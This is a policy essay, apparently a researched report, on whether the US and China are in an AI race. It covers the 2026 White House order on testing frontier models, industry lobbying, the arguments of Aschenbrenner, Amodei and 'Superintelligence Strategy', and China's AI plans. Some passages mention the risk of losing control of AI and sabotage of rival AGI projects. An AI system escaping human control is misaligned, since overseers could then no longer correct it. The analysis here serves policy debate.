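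Vance's answer contains most of the argument for a race to AGI, but he gave it in conversation and admitted he was uncertain, and no policy followed from it. The administration never settled the disagreement in public. Its plan could satisfy both groups because building data centres faster and having fewer rules help a country in either kind of race.

### Why the White House drafted a testing order

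Anthropic's Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, changed the administration's approach. Anthropic gave access to the government and to a small group of technology companies and banks whose software many others depend on, in a programme called Project Glasswing, but did not release the model to the public. Kahn reports that the White House then stopped Anthropic from admitting more companies, because of national security concerns.

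In early May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had favoured innovation without guardrails "in a bid to beat China".

Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order to establish a regular process for such testing. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run it. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, which drew a public rebuke from Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

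The draft was much milder than Hassett's idea. A company could ask the government whether a new model was a "covered frontier model", based on its performance in classified tests of hacking ability. If it was, the company could let the government examine it for up to 90 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government would choose these partners together. All of this was voluntary. The draft also ruled out a compulsory licence, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

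Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported the arrangement. They had commercial reasons to do so, since the government was already deciding who could use Mythos, and a known procedure with a time limit would be easier to plan around. Many of Trump's supporters wanted something stricter. That week his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others signed a letter urging him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. A poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that 79% of Republican voters favoured testing before release.

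### What happened on 21 May

Trump was due to sign the order on the afternoon of Thursday 21 May, with the heads of technology companies beside him. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still advised Trump, had attended briefings on the draft earlier that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it.

He then changed his mind, or had never meant it. According to press accounts that Kahn cites, Sacks telephoned Trump on Thursday to object, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced models, made similar calls. Opponents of the order also reportedly tried to get Vance's staff to raise concerns.

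Trump announced the postponement to reporters that morning, while some of the executives were still on their way to Washington. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) has the fullest version of his explanation. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it", and that the United States was leading China and everyone else and he did not want to get in the way. He also said AI was creating many jobs and the order "could have been a blocker".

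Sacks seems to have given Trump somewhat different reasons. According to Kahn's summary of Politico's reporting, Sacks feared that voluntary testing would become a licence in practice and slow new releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Lennett adds that Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Slower releases could affect the contest with China, but the worry about what a future Democratic president might do mainly concerns domestic regulation.

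Some of Nextgov's sources said that several of the invited chief executives could not attend the ceremony. This could also have been a reason to postpone it, but it does not explain why Trump criticised the order itself.

### What became of the order

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June, twelve days after postponing it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) kept nearly all of the draft. The most important change gave the government up to 30 days with a new model instead of 90, though some companies had wanted 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found only one other notable difference, a formal role for the commerce secretary in the consultations.

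People close to the negotiations disagreed about who had won. A source told Axios that Sacks had obtained the shorter period and kept the system voluntary when others wanted it compulsory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause against licensing. That clause was already in the May draft, so Sacks cannot have won it by stopping the ceremony. Sean Cooksey, formerly Vance's counsel and now at the lobbying firm BGR, thought Sacks had won a battle over timing but "lost the war".

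The government soon went well beyond the order. Later in June it made Anthropic withdraw its newest model, Fable 5, from public use because of security fears. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

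Critics who disagree on much else described the result in similar terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both argued that the government was now, in effect, licensing frontier models. Just Security pointed out that compulsory licensing would have required authority under an existing law or a new one from Congress, and that the order cited no such law. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* complained that the government could suspend a company's main product at short notice, using criteria the public had never seen.

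The restrictions eventually ended, and Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November. In August officials completed the testing framework that the order had called for, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still secret in mid-October.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people who had attended White House briefings, that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. This is a strange choice for security, because an open model, unlike a closed one, cannot be withdrawn after release. It makes more sense as part of a race for adoption. The strongest open models are Chinese, and a testing period would have made it harder for American ones to compete. Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, sent staff to some of the meetings on the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI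 framework under wraps* (2026).

### The argument that a race requires deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win an AI race. He sums up the reasoning as "win first, tidy up later". On this view, reaching new capabilities before the rival matters most, and rules slow developers down, so the government should remove them and accept some danger for now. Once the country has won, it can write the rules from a position of strength.

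He sees this belief reflected in Trump's January 2025 order, Vance's Paris speech that February and Senator Ted Cruz's advice to "outrace" China instead of copying European regulation. He also sees a version of it in China, where regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI in 2023 but kept strict controls on content.

Abiri thinks the argument depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation greatly slows companies down, and that a country is safer if it develops AI faster with fewer rules. He challenges the first by citing how quickly Chinese models have caught up.

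He argues against the second by citing research that has generally found that environmental rules do little harm to competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This is weak evidence about AI, because a carmaker has years to prepare for a new emissions limit, whereas AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a three-month delay is a large part of a model's commercial life.

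His case against the third assumption is stronger. He argues that without rules, cyberattacks and large-scale misinformation become harder to contain in the near term. Later, AI could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually a government might rush to deploy an AGI that it cannot control. A country can suffer all these harms from its own companies' models, whether or not it is ahead of China.

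Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who want a simple story. That may be so, but they may also sincerely believe it, since people often believe what suits them. He also sets aside the question of whether there is a race, so his article shows how officials use the idea but not whether they are sincere.

### Speed as a form of security

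The administration responds that moving fast protects the country. In the June order, Trump promised to work with industry to quickly deploy secure, advanced AI against any threat to the country. The action plan says AI can be an excellent defensive tool for hospitals, utilities and other operators with little money for security. If China will soon have models as good at hacking as Mythos, Americans need to find and fix the weaknesses in their software first.

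This is a good argument for getting such models to defenders quickly, but not for giving them to everyone else at the same time, since a public release also helps attackers. The draft that Trump refused to sign in May would have given selected defenders early access, although they might have had to wait up to 90 days for it. Security concerns were therefore a reason to shorten the delay, as the June order did, but a poor reason to abandon the system.

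How much the delay would have reduced the American lead over China depends on the size of that lead. The experts Axios described in 2025 put it at a few months to a couple of years. If American models are six months ahead, holding each one back for 90 days would halve the lead in released models, and holding it for 30 days would reduce the lead by a sixth. If they are two years ahead, a 90-day delay would reduce it by an eighth. These reductions would not accumulate, because a company can keep developing its next model while officials test the current one.

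For the same reason, the delay would have mattered much less in a race to AGI. A company could still have used the new model in its own research during the testing period, which is the use that is supposed to produce the runaway lead. Some revenue would have arrived later, which might have slowed investment a little. But customers would have had to wait, and some might have chosen another supplier. Trump's objection makes most sense if he meant a lead in products and markets.

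### Belief in the race and use of it

Trump may well have meant what he said on 21 May, since postponing the order embarrassed officials who had spent weeks on the draft and disappointed guests who were already travelling to see him sign it. The main change in the revised order was a shorter wait for companies, which someone worried about falling behind would have wanted. According to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026), the government said on the day he postponed the order that it was taking more stakes in technology companies to promote quantum computing, so general opposition to government involvement in business would not explain his decision.

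Yet the American lead over China can hardly have changed between 21 May and 2 June. If a voluntary preview of new models had seriously endangered that lead, a shorter preview should still have worried Trump. Sacks, however, had obtained some concessions in that time. He and the other callers had their own objections to the draft, and Trump cited China when he explained his decision to the public. The race was at least partly an argument that people with other interests knew would persuade him.

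The events of late June are stronger evidence, because the administration gave up more. It kept new models from two of the country's leading AI companies away from most of their customers, which RANE warned could hand Chinese competitors a victory. Officials who put winning the market above everything else would not have done this, though officials racing to AGI might have, since a state in that race has reasons to keep its best models secret and the companies could continue their research. But the government said it was worried about security, and its later framework did not restrict open models, which a policy of secrecy would have restricted.

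Trump and his advisers probably believe they are competing with China, mainly for markets and military advantage. That belief led them to delay a mild order for twelve days and shorten a voluntary testing period by 60 days, but they still held back American models once they thought the models were dangerous.

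## What Silicon Valley told Washington about a race with China

When Trump postponed his order on testing AI models in May 2026, he said it might have got in the way of America's lead over China. Technology companies had been making versions of this argument to Washington since at least 2017, to resist regulation and to win public money and military contracts. The evidence suggests that many officials already saw China as a rival in AI, and that the companies had more influence over which race officials thought they were in than over whether they believed they were in one. Some critics go further than the evidence supports and conclude that the companies created the government's belief in a race.

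### Who made the argument

The fullest account is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They trace the argument about a race with China since 2017 through congressional hearings, advertisements, essays and industry papers, and compare what companies and investors said about China with what they wanted from the government. Lu summarised the main findings in Transformer, which Hashim edits. Companies and investors used the same warning about China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

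This method shows who used the argument and who stood to gain. It is less useful for showing what officials would have believed if nobody had lobbied them. Lu also discloses a conflict of interest: Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funded two of the research centres that Lu names as influences on the Biden administration.

Lu dates American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China published its 2030 target. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company could not keep up without billions of dollars of public money. The New Yorker uncovered the episode in 2026. When officials asked for his source, Altman said "I've heard things", according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala,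 2026) adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the project. One official who looked into the claim decided it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

The New Yorker also reported that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, once suggested that the company could enrich itself by playing China, Russia and other powers against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. He was responding to a policy adviser who had presented ways to avoid an arms race, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. OpenAI calls this description "ridiculous", but former employees stand by it.

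If the reports are accurate, people at OpenAI saw early on that fear of a rival could bring in money. But the officials had their own information about China, checked Altman's claim, and were not fooled. OpenAI got its first billion dollars from Microsoft instead.

In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg cited Chinese competition in defending Facebook before the Senate, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of its users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese companies, and said that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind. A press photographer captured his notes, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, in case he was asked about it.

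Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. His warnings began after that effort failed, which suggests opportunism, although years of being shut out of China could also have changed his mind. He was still making the argument in August 2026, when he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report.

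The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found that companies and security officials used the race as an argument against antitrust and privacy rules as well. In its view, the idea of a race grew from "a sporadic talking point" into an institutional position, promoted by joint bodies of officials, soldiers and executives.

Two defence suppliers asked for more military spending. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said that either America would own AI or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir signed a ten-year agreement with the Army in 2025 worth up to $10 billion, but it gained less than that from talk of a race, because the agreement combined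 dozens of existing contracts.

In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", above a code linking to a five-point plan.

OpenAI went furthest in linking specific policies to China. In March 2025 it sent the White House its suggestions for what became the action plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in the submission and invoked it in every policy proposal.

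The White House adopted some of what OpenAI wanted, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and pressure on states to regulate less. It left out OpenAI's request for freedom to train models on copyrighted material. The overlap is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the White House, because Trump had committed to deregulation and more energy production before OpenAI wrote its proposals.

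### One rival, many demands

Companies that agreed about the threat from China disagreed about what to do. Transformer and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quote these examples:

| Company or investor | Warning about China | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Data centres, government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| Anthropic | China could surpass America "economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter export controls |
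| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | A Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
| Scale AI | The country that puts new technology into its armed forces fastest "wins" | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |

Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips abroad, used the race to argue against the controls that Anthropic supported.

These demands mostly match the companies' commercial interests. Export controls do little harm to Anthropic, which sells no chips, and they hold back its Chinese competitors. But this doesn't show that anyone was lying, because an executive who sincerely believed his company's work was vital to the country would also ask the government to help it.

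The investor Marc Andreessen made the most sweeping case against regulation in a 2023 essay, where he wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not. If that is true, almost any safety rule is a bad idea, because it reduces a lesser risk while the delay it causes increases the greatest one. He didn't show that any particular rule would cause enough delay to matter.

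In 2024 his firm paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the warnings about China may not have affected his decision. He said the bill singled out models by size and cost when it should have considered how risky their use was.

The campaign became national in 2025. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race, and the group's chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead". Lawfare reported that advertisements supporting the proposed ban on state AI laws used the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". After the Senate rejected the ban, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI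 superiority".

Opponents of regulation have also warned against regulating AI as China does. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, quotes a speaker who cautioned against adopting China's "state-driven approach." This warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulation would let China win. If China already regulates its companies heavily, rules alone cannot explain why America would lose. A lobbyist could reply that China's rules mainly concern political content, and that its government can relax them whenever it wants.

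### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Two essays from 2024 argued that winning the race would bring far more than market share. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", which called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected AGI to take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, so a lead of a few months could be decisive. In the passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he claimed that the leader would be able to destroy a rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent, with few casualties of its own.

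He therefore wanted the United States to spend about a trillion dollars on compute and electricity and, once it was clearly going to win, to offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on who could build superintelligence. In return, the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

Aschenbrenner also had a safety argument for racing. A country with a "healthy lead" could use some of it to make its AI safe, whereas a country only just ahead could not. This agrees with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a race becomes safer as the leader pulls ahead. When enmity between rivals is 0.5, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the risk of disaster from 80% to 60%. But if the effort to get ahead doubles enmity to 1, the risk goes back up to 80%. The case for racing therefore depends on whether a country can extend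 its lead without making its rivals more hostile. Aschenbrenner proposed to extend it by preparing for overwhelming military superiority, which could make them more hostile.

Rendall and colleagues also object to Aschenbrenner's assumptions that China would not attack before America won, that Washington could then intimidate China or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses, and that American leaders would choose to use their lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but they argue that an American monopoly might also help a would-be dictator in Washington.

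Aschenbrenner forecast what would happen "if and when" China's Communist Party mobilised for AGI, but he did not say that China was already racing. Five months later Jacob Helberg, of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Reuters that China was racing.

Soon after publishing the essay, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres. It now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He profits if people act on his argument, so critics have reason to be suspicious. But the fund would lose money if he had overestimated demand for compute, so it is some evidence that he believes his forecast.

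Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a research organisation that advises the government. The allies would build powerful AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer other countries the economic benefits, backed by the threat of a much stronger military. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

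After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Amodei argued that equality with China would not be enough, because China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and take "a commanding lead on the global stage". Jake Sullivan had similarly wanted as large a lead as possible in chips.

Amodei placed more weight on allies than Aschenbrenner did, but gave China's leaders less reason to cooperate. Aschenbrenner proposed leaving their political system alone. Amodei, by Transformer's account, expected authoritarian countries to become liberal democracies in return for the benefits of AI. A party that wants to stay in power would probably see this as a threat, and might try harder to build AGI itself.

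### Opposition within the industry

"Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, rejected a government race to AGI. Wang and Eric Schmidt, both well-known supporters of competing with China, wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Schmidt had chaired the AI commission of 2021, and Wang's advertisement about winning the "AI war" had appeared six weeks earlier.

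Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would fail because China would not wait for it to succeed. A rival that feared permanent defeat would first spy on the project, then sabotage it with cyberattacks or insiders, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. They expected the United States to do the same to a Chinese project. If both governments understood this, neither would try for a monopoly. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

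They also feared that officials in a close race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI to avoid falling behind, much as some people during the Cold War said they would rather be dead than red.

The deterrence argument depends on sabotage being effective, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. A cyberattack might only delay a project. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They find that hard to imagine unless one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself very rapidly. If neither country would bomb the other's data centres, the threat will not deter a crash programme, though the danger of losing control of the AI would still be a reason not to start one.

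The two documents Wang signed are consistent. "Superintelligence Strategy" opposes a race to AGI but supports a military race and economic competition. It recommends making more chips and drones in America and restricting China's access to advanced chips.

Some engineers objected to military work altogether. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. The letter said that Google "should not be in the business of war". Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

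Others in Silicon Valley were furious. In 2019 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, accused Google of working with China's military while refusing to work with America's. Palantir took over some of the work on Maven. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise on weapons, and its executives cited a global competition for leadership in AI. The following month the company told the White House that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of that competition.

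The protesters were not typical of everyone who worked on AI. In a 2020 CSET survey, most American AI professionals were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, especially humanitarian ones. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other military uses, such as logistics. They had little trust in national militaries or Chinese technology companies. Both surveys measured attitudes to military work, which are a poor guide to whether respondents thought China was racing to AGI.

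### The case that the companies created the belief

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes the most direct attack on the idea of a race in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which he first circulated in 2025. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that China's approach to AI does not fit this description. In his view, the existing race to AGI is mainly between US companies, and many of those who warn about China benefit directly, through investments, looser rules or political influence.

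He takes superintelligence seriously and thinks it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely. He worries that politicians disagree about this without noticing. Some want to win a race to superintelligence, while others want to stay ahead in an important but ordinary technology, and both groups support many of the same policies. A rival government could not tell from those policies which aim was behind them, which would make deterrence and agreements harder. China might then start racing in response, turning a fictional race into a real one.

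Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted nearly all of this account. The phrase covers officials, research centres and journalists as well as companies, so even if he is right about China, his conclusion doesn't show that companies were responsible for Washington's mistake.

The links between companies and officials are certainly close, as Transformer's examples from the second Trump administration show:

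- Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI.
- Sriram Krishnan, a senior AI adviser, had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz.
- David Sacks, the AI czar until March 2026, had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI.
- Vice President JD Vance had worked for one of Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign.

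Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman and Karp personally. The donations probably gained them goodwill and access, but each was less than half a percent of the $239 million the fund raised.

The Biden administration had different connections. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, RAND, and fellowships that placed AI specialists in government. It had also given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic. The ideas about AGI that spread among Biden's officials were also common at both companies.

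Rendall and colleagues compare the technology lobby to earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats. Those groups had an interest in confrontation and knew things that the public did not. The comparison is only partly right, because AI companies know better than officials how quickly their models are improving but have no special knowledge of what China's leaders intend. Officials who believe that AGI is close may well have got the idea from a company, but they have better sources on whether Beijing is racing to build it, including the intelligence agencies.

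### Officials who did not need persuading

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 and recruited Google to work on it. In 2019 Mark Esper, the secretary of defence, urged technology companies to help the military with AI because of China's ambitions. In both cases officials were trying to persuade the companies. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature by He and Heeks, found that state actors and policy commentators were the main force behind the idea of an AI cold war, though critics say the idea also serves companies.

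Relations between Washington and Beijing had already deteriorated over trade, Taiwan and telecommunications equipment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes competition over technology as "already tense" before generative AI intensified it. "There's an open secret in DC: attach the word China to anything," said Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, and "you can get it done". This is a cynical view of lobbying, but it implies that Washington was worried about China before the lobbyists arrived.

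Some of the lobbyists probably believe what they say. Robert Wright, who often criticises hostility to China, writes in the NonZero Newsletter that Amodei's views seem "more genuinely ideological, and less opportunistic" than Altman's. Anthropic's conduct supports this. In September 2025 it stopped selling its models to companies under Chinese control, and an executive told the Financial Times that the decision would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic also benefited, because the decision kept its models away from competitors who might copy them. But few other companies have given up nearly as much revenue to act on their warnings about China.

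The change of government in 2025 gives the best indication of what companies influenced. Biden's officials had ties to people who expected AGI soon, and they restricted chip exports. Trump's officials had ties to investors and companies that wanted to sell American technology, and several of these officials preferred exports. Both administrations said they were competing with China, so their allies in the industry may have had more influence on which race they thought they were in, and on the policies that followed, than on whether they thought they were in one. Each president may also have chosen advisers who already agreed with him and who had friends in like-minded companies.

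### Telling influence from agreement

A lobbyist will say the same things in public whether they changed an official's mind or the official already agreed with them. Other kinds of evidence could distinguish the two cases.

Officials' careers make it hard to establish whether their views on AI came before their contact with Silicon Valley. Kratsios worked for Thiel before he joined the first Trump administration in 2017 and helped to run its AI policy. His earlier views cannot have come from Scale AI, because he went there only after leaving the administration, but they might have come from Thiel. Ben Buchanan wrote about AI and national security at CSET before he advised Biden, so he did not need a company to bring the subject to his attention. But CSET's main funder also supported OpenAI.

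Internal documents such as emails, meeting notes and early drafts would help more, because they could show whether officials copied companies' claims about China or checked them against intelligence reports. The 2017 episode is one of the few cases where such evidence has become public, and in that case officials checked the claims. In 2024 the Review Commission, one of whose members was advising Palantir's chief executive, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. It would be useful to know whether anyone checked companies' claims before it did so.

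Researchers could also compare officials of the same party, with similar experience and access to intelligence, who had different amounts of contact with AI companies. If those with more contact came to believe in a race to AGI while the others kept worrying about trade and weapons, the companies probably persuaded them. If both groups changed their minds after ChatGPT appeared, the technology would better explain the change.

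A company's sincerity is easier to judge when its interests change. A lobbyist who talked about China only to avoid restrictions should drop the subject when restrictions become useful, and should never ask for any that would hurt his own business. The leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, which is evidence against the view that they had talked about the race only to avoid restrictions. Officials can be judged similarly by whether they keep to a belief when the companies closest to them want something else. Biden's officials kept to theirs in 2022, when they restricted Nvidia's sales, but this was a weaker test because Nvidia was never among the companies they listened to most.

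## China's national AI plans and what they say about AGI

In several national AI plans published since 2017, China's leaders have set targets for the size of the AI industry and the number of people who use AI, and have called for independence from foreign technology. The plans mention general AI only briefly, using a term that may not mean AGI. Jacob Helberg said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, but his commission's report cited no Chinese plan to build it.

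Public plans are better evidence than speeches, though they would not reveal a secret project. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, explains that China's five-year plans shape budgets, regulation and officials' incentives for years.

### The plan of 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives three stages, each with targets for the AI industry itself and for the industries related to it:

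| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep up with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to gain a first-mover advantage. It said developed countries had already made AI a major national strategy, and admitted China was behind them in basic theory, high-end chips and software. It also hoped AI would help with an ageing population, pollution and slower growth. Companies were to choose which technologies to pursue, while the government planned, regulated and paid for basic research.

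American intelligence agencies interpret the 2030 goal as a plan to overtake the United States. This is a fair inference, since the United States was the main centre of AI innovation in 2017. But the plan's numerical targets are for industrial output, and China could reach them without building AGI.

Xi Jinping, China's leader, used similar language in October 2018, when he led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials who lead the Communist Party. He called AI a strategic lever for seizing the initiative in global scientific and technological competition, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*.

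### From ChatGPT to AI Plus

The Politburo first mentioned general AI in public in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In its summary of a meeting about the economy, it told officials to attach importance to developing general AI, create a good environment for innovation and guard against risks. The summary set no target and did not mention a rival.

Xi led a second Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's success. He wanted China to build AI hardware and software that it controlled, and to set up systems for monitoring AI risks and responding to emergencies. He also told the Politburo to 占领先机、赢得优势, roughly "seize the initiative and win an advantage". The Jamestown Foundation translates the first half as "seize the decisive opportunity", but the Chinese has no word for "decisive". The addition makes Xi sound as if he believed in a decisive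 strategic advantage, when any government might use the original phrase about an industry it wanted to lead.

The AI Plus initiative followed in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council document that launched it, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), set adoption targets of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. By 2035, China is to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

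If these targets belong to a race at all, it is a race to adopt AI. A country could reach 90% with phones and software agents much like today's, and a laboratory that built AGI in secret would not raise the figure. Transformer points out that the AI Plus document does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

Local governments have adopted the targets. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), a five-year AI plan for a city-region of about 30 million people, repeats the 90% figure and adds a local goal of more than 250 billion yuan for the core AI industry. These targets give Chongqing officials a reason to get factories and hospitals to use AI.

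### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Concordia AI counts 30, presumably by a different method, but also finds that AI has become much more prominent. It says the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one concentrates on putting it to use.

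The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* discusses competition more openly than the AI Plus targets do. EUCLERA's English version describes rivalry between major countries as "more intricate and intense than ever" and calls for China to gain the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". When it applies this to AI, it refers to strategic advantages "in AI industrial applications".

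Chorzempa finds the plan strikingly similar to the White House's 2025 action plan. Both governments describe AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and use, and favour open models despite the risks. The main difference he sees is that Washington wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing gives the state a larger role in providing chips, computing networks and data that do not depend on the United States.

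The plan uses its strongest language about this independence, promising "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other technologies. According to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, the planners did not explain the phrase, but an article in the journal of the party's main training school offered some clues. It justified unconventional methods by pointing to America's subsidies for chip factories and to Trump's Genesis Mission. American officials had themselves justified such programmes partly by pointing to China.

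Readers disagreed about the plan's tone. A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) called it "remarkably subdued" on AI, given how well Chinese models were doing. Others noticed its confidence. Meicen Sun, quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), said that five years earlier Chinese science officials were still trying not to fall too far behind the United States. Both impressions can be right, because a government can be confident of its position in AI without expecting AI to transform the world within a few years.

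The planners gave general AI half a sentence. After encouraging work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, they added that China should explore development paths for it. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, did not mention general AI. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to DigiChina, concludes that Beijing regards it as worthwhile but not urgent.

### One phrase, two translations

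The Chinese term in the plan is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". The first two, *tongyong*, mean "general" or "general-purpose", as in a tool that suits many jobs. Translators therefore disagree about whether the term means AGI or only AI with many uses. The plan's words are 探索通用人工智能发展路径, and each reading commits the state to something different:

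| | As AGI | As general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | "Explore pathways towards artificial general intelligence" | "Explore ways of developing general-purpose AI" |
| What the state would support | Research into systems about as capable as people, which did not yet exist when the plan was written | Better versions of models like ChatGPT and DeepSeek's, which already handle many kinds of task |
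| Signs of success | A system that reaches human level | More capable and cheaper models with more uses |

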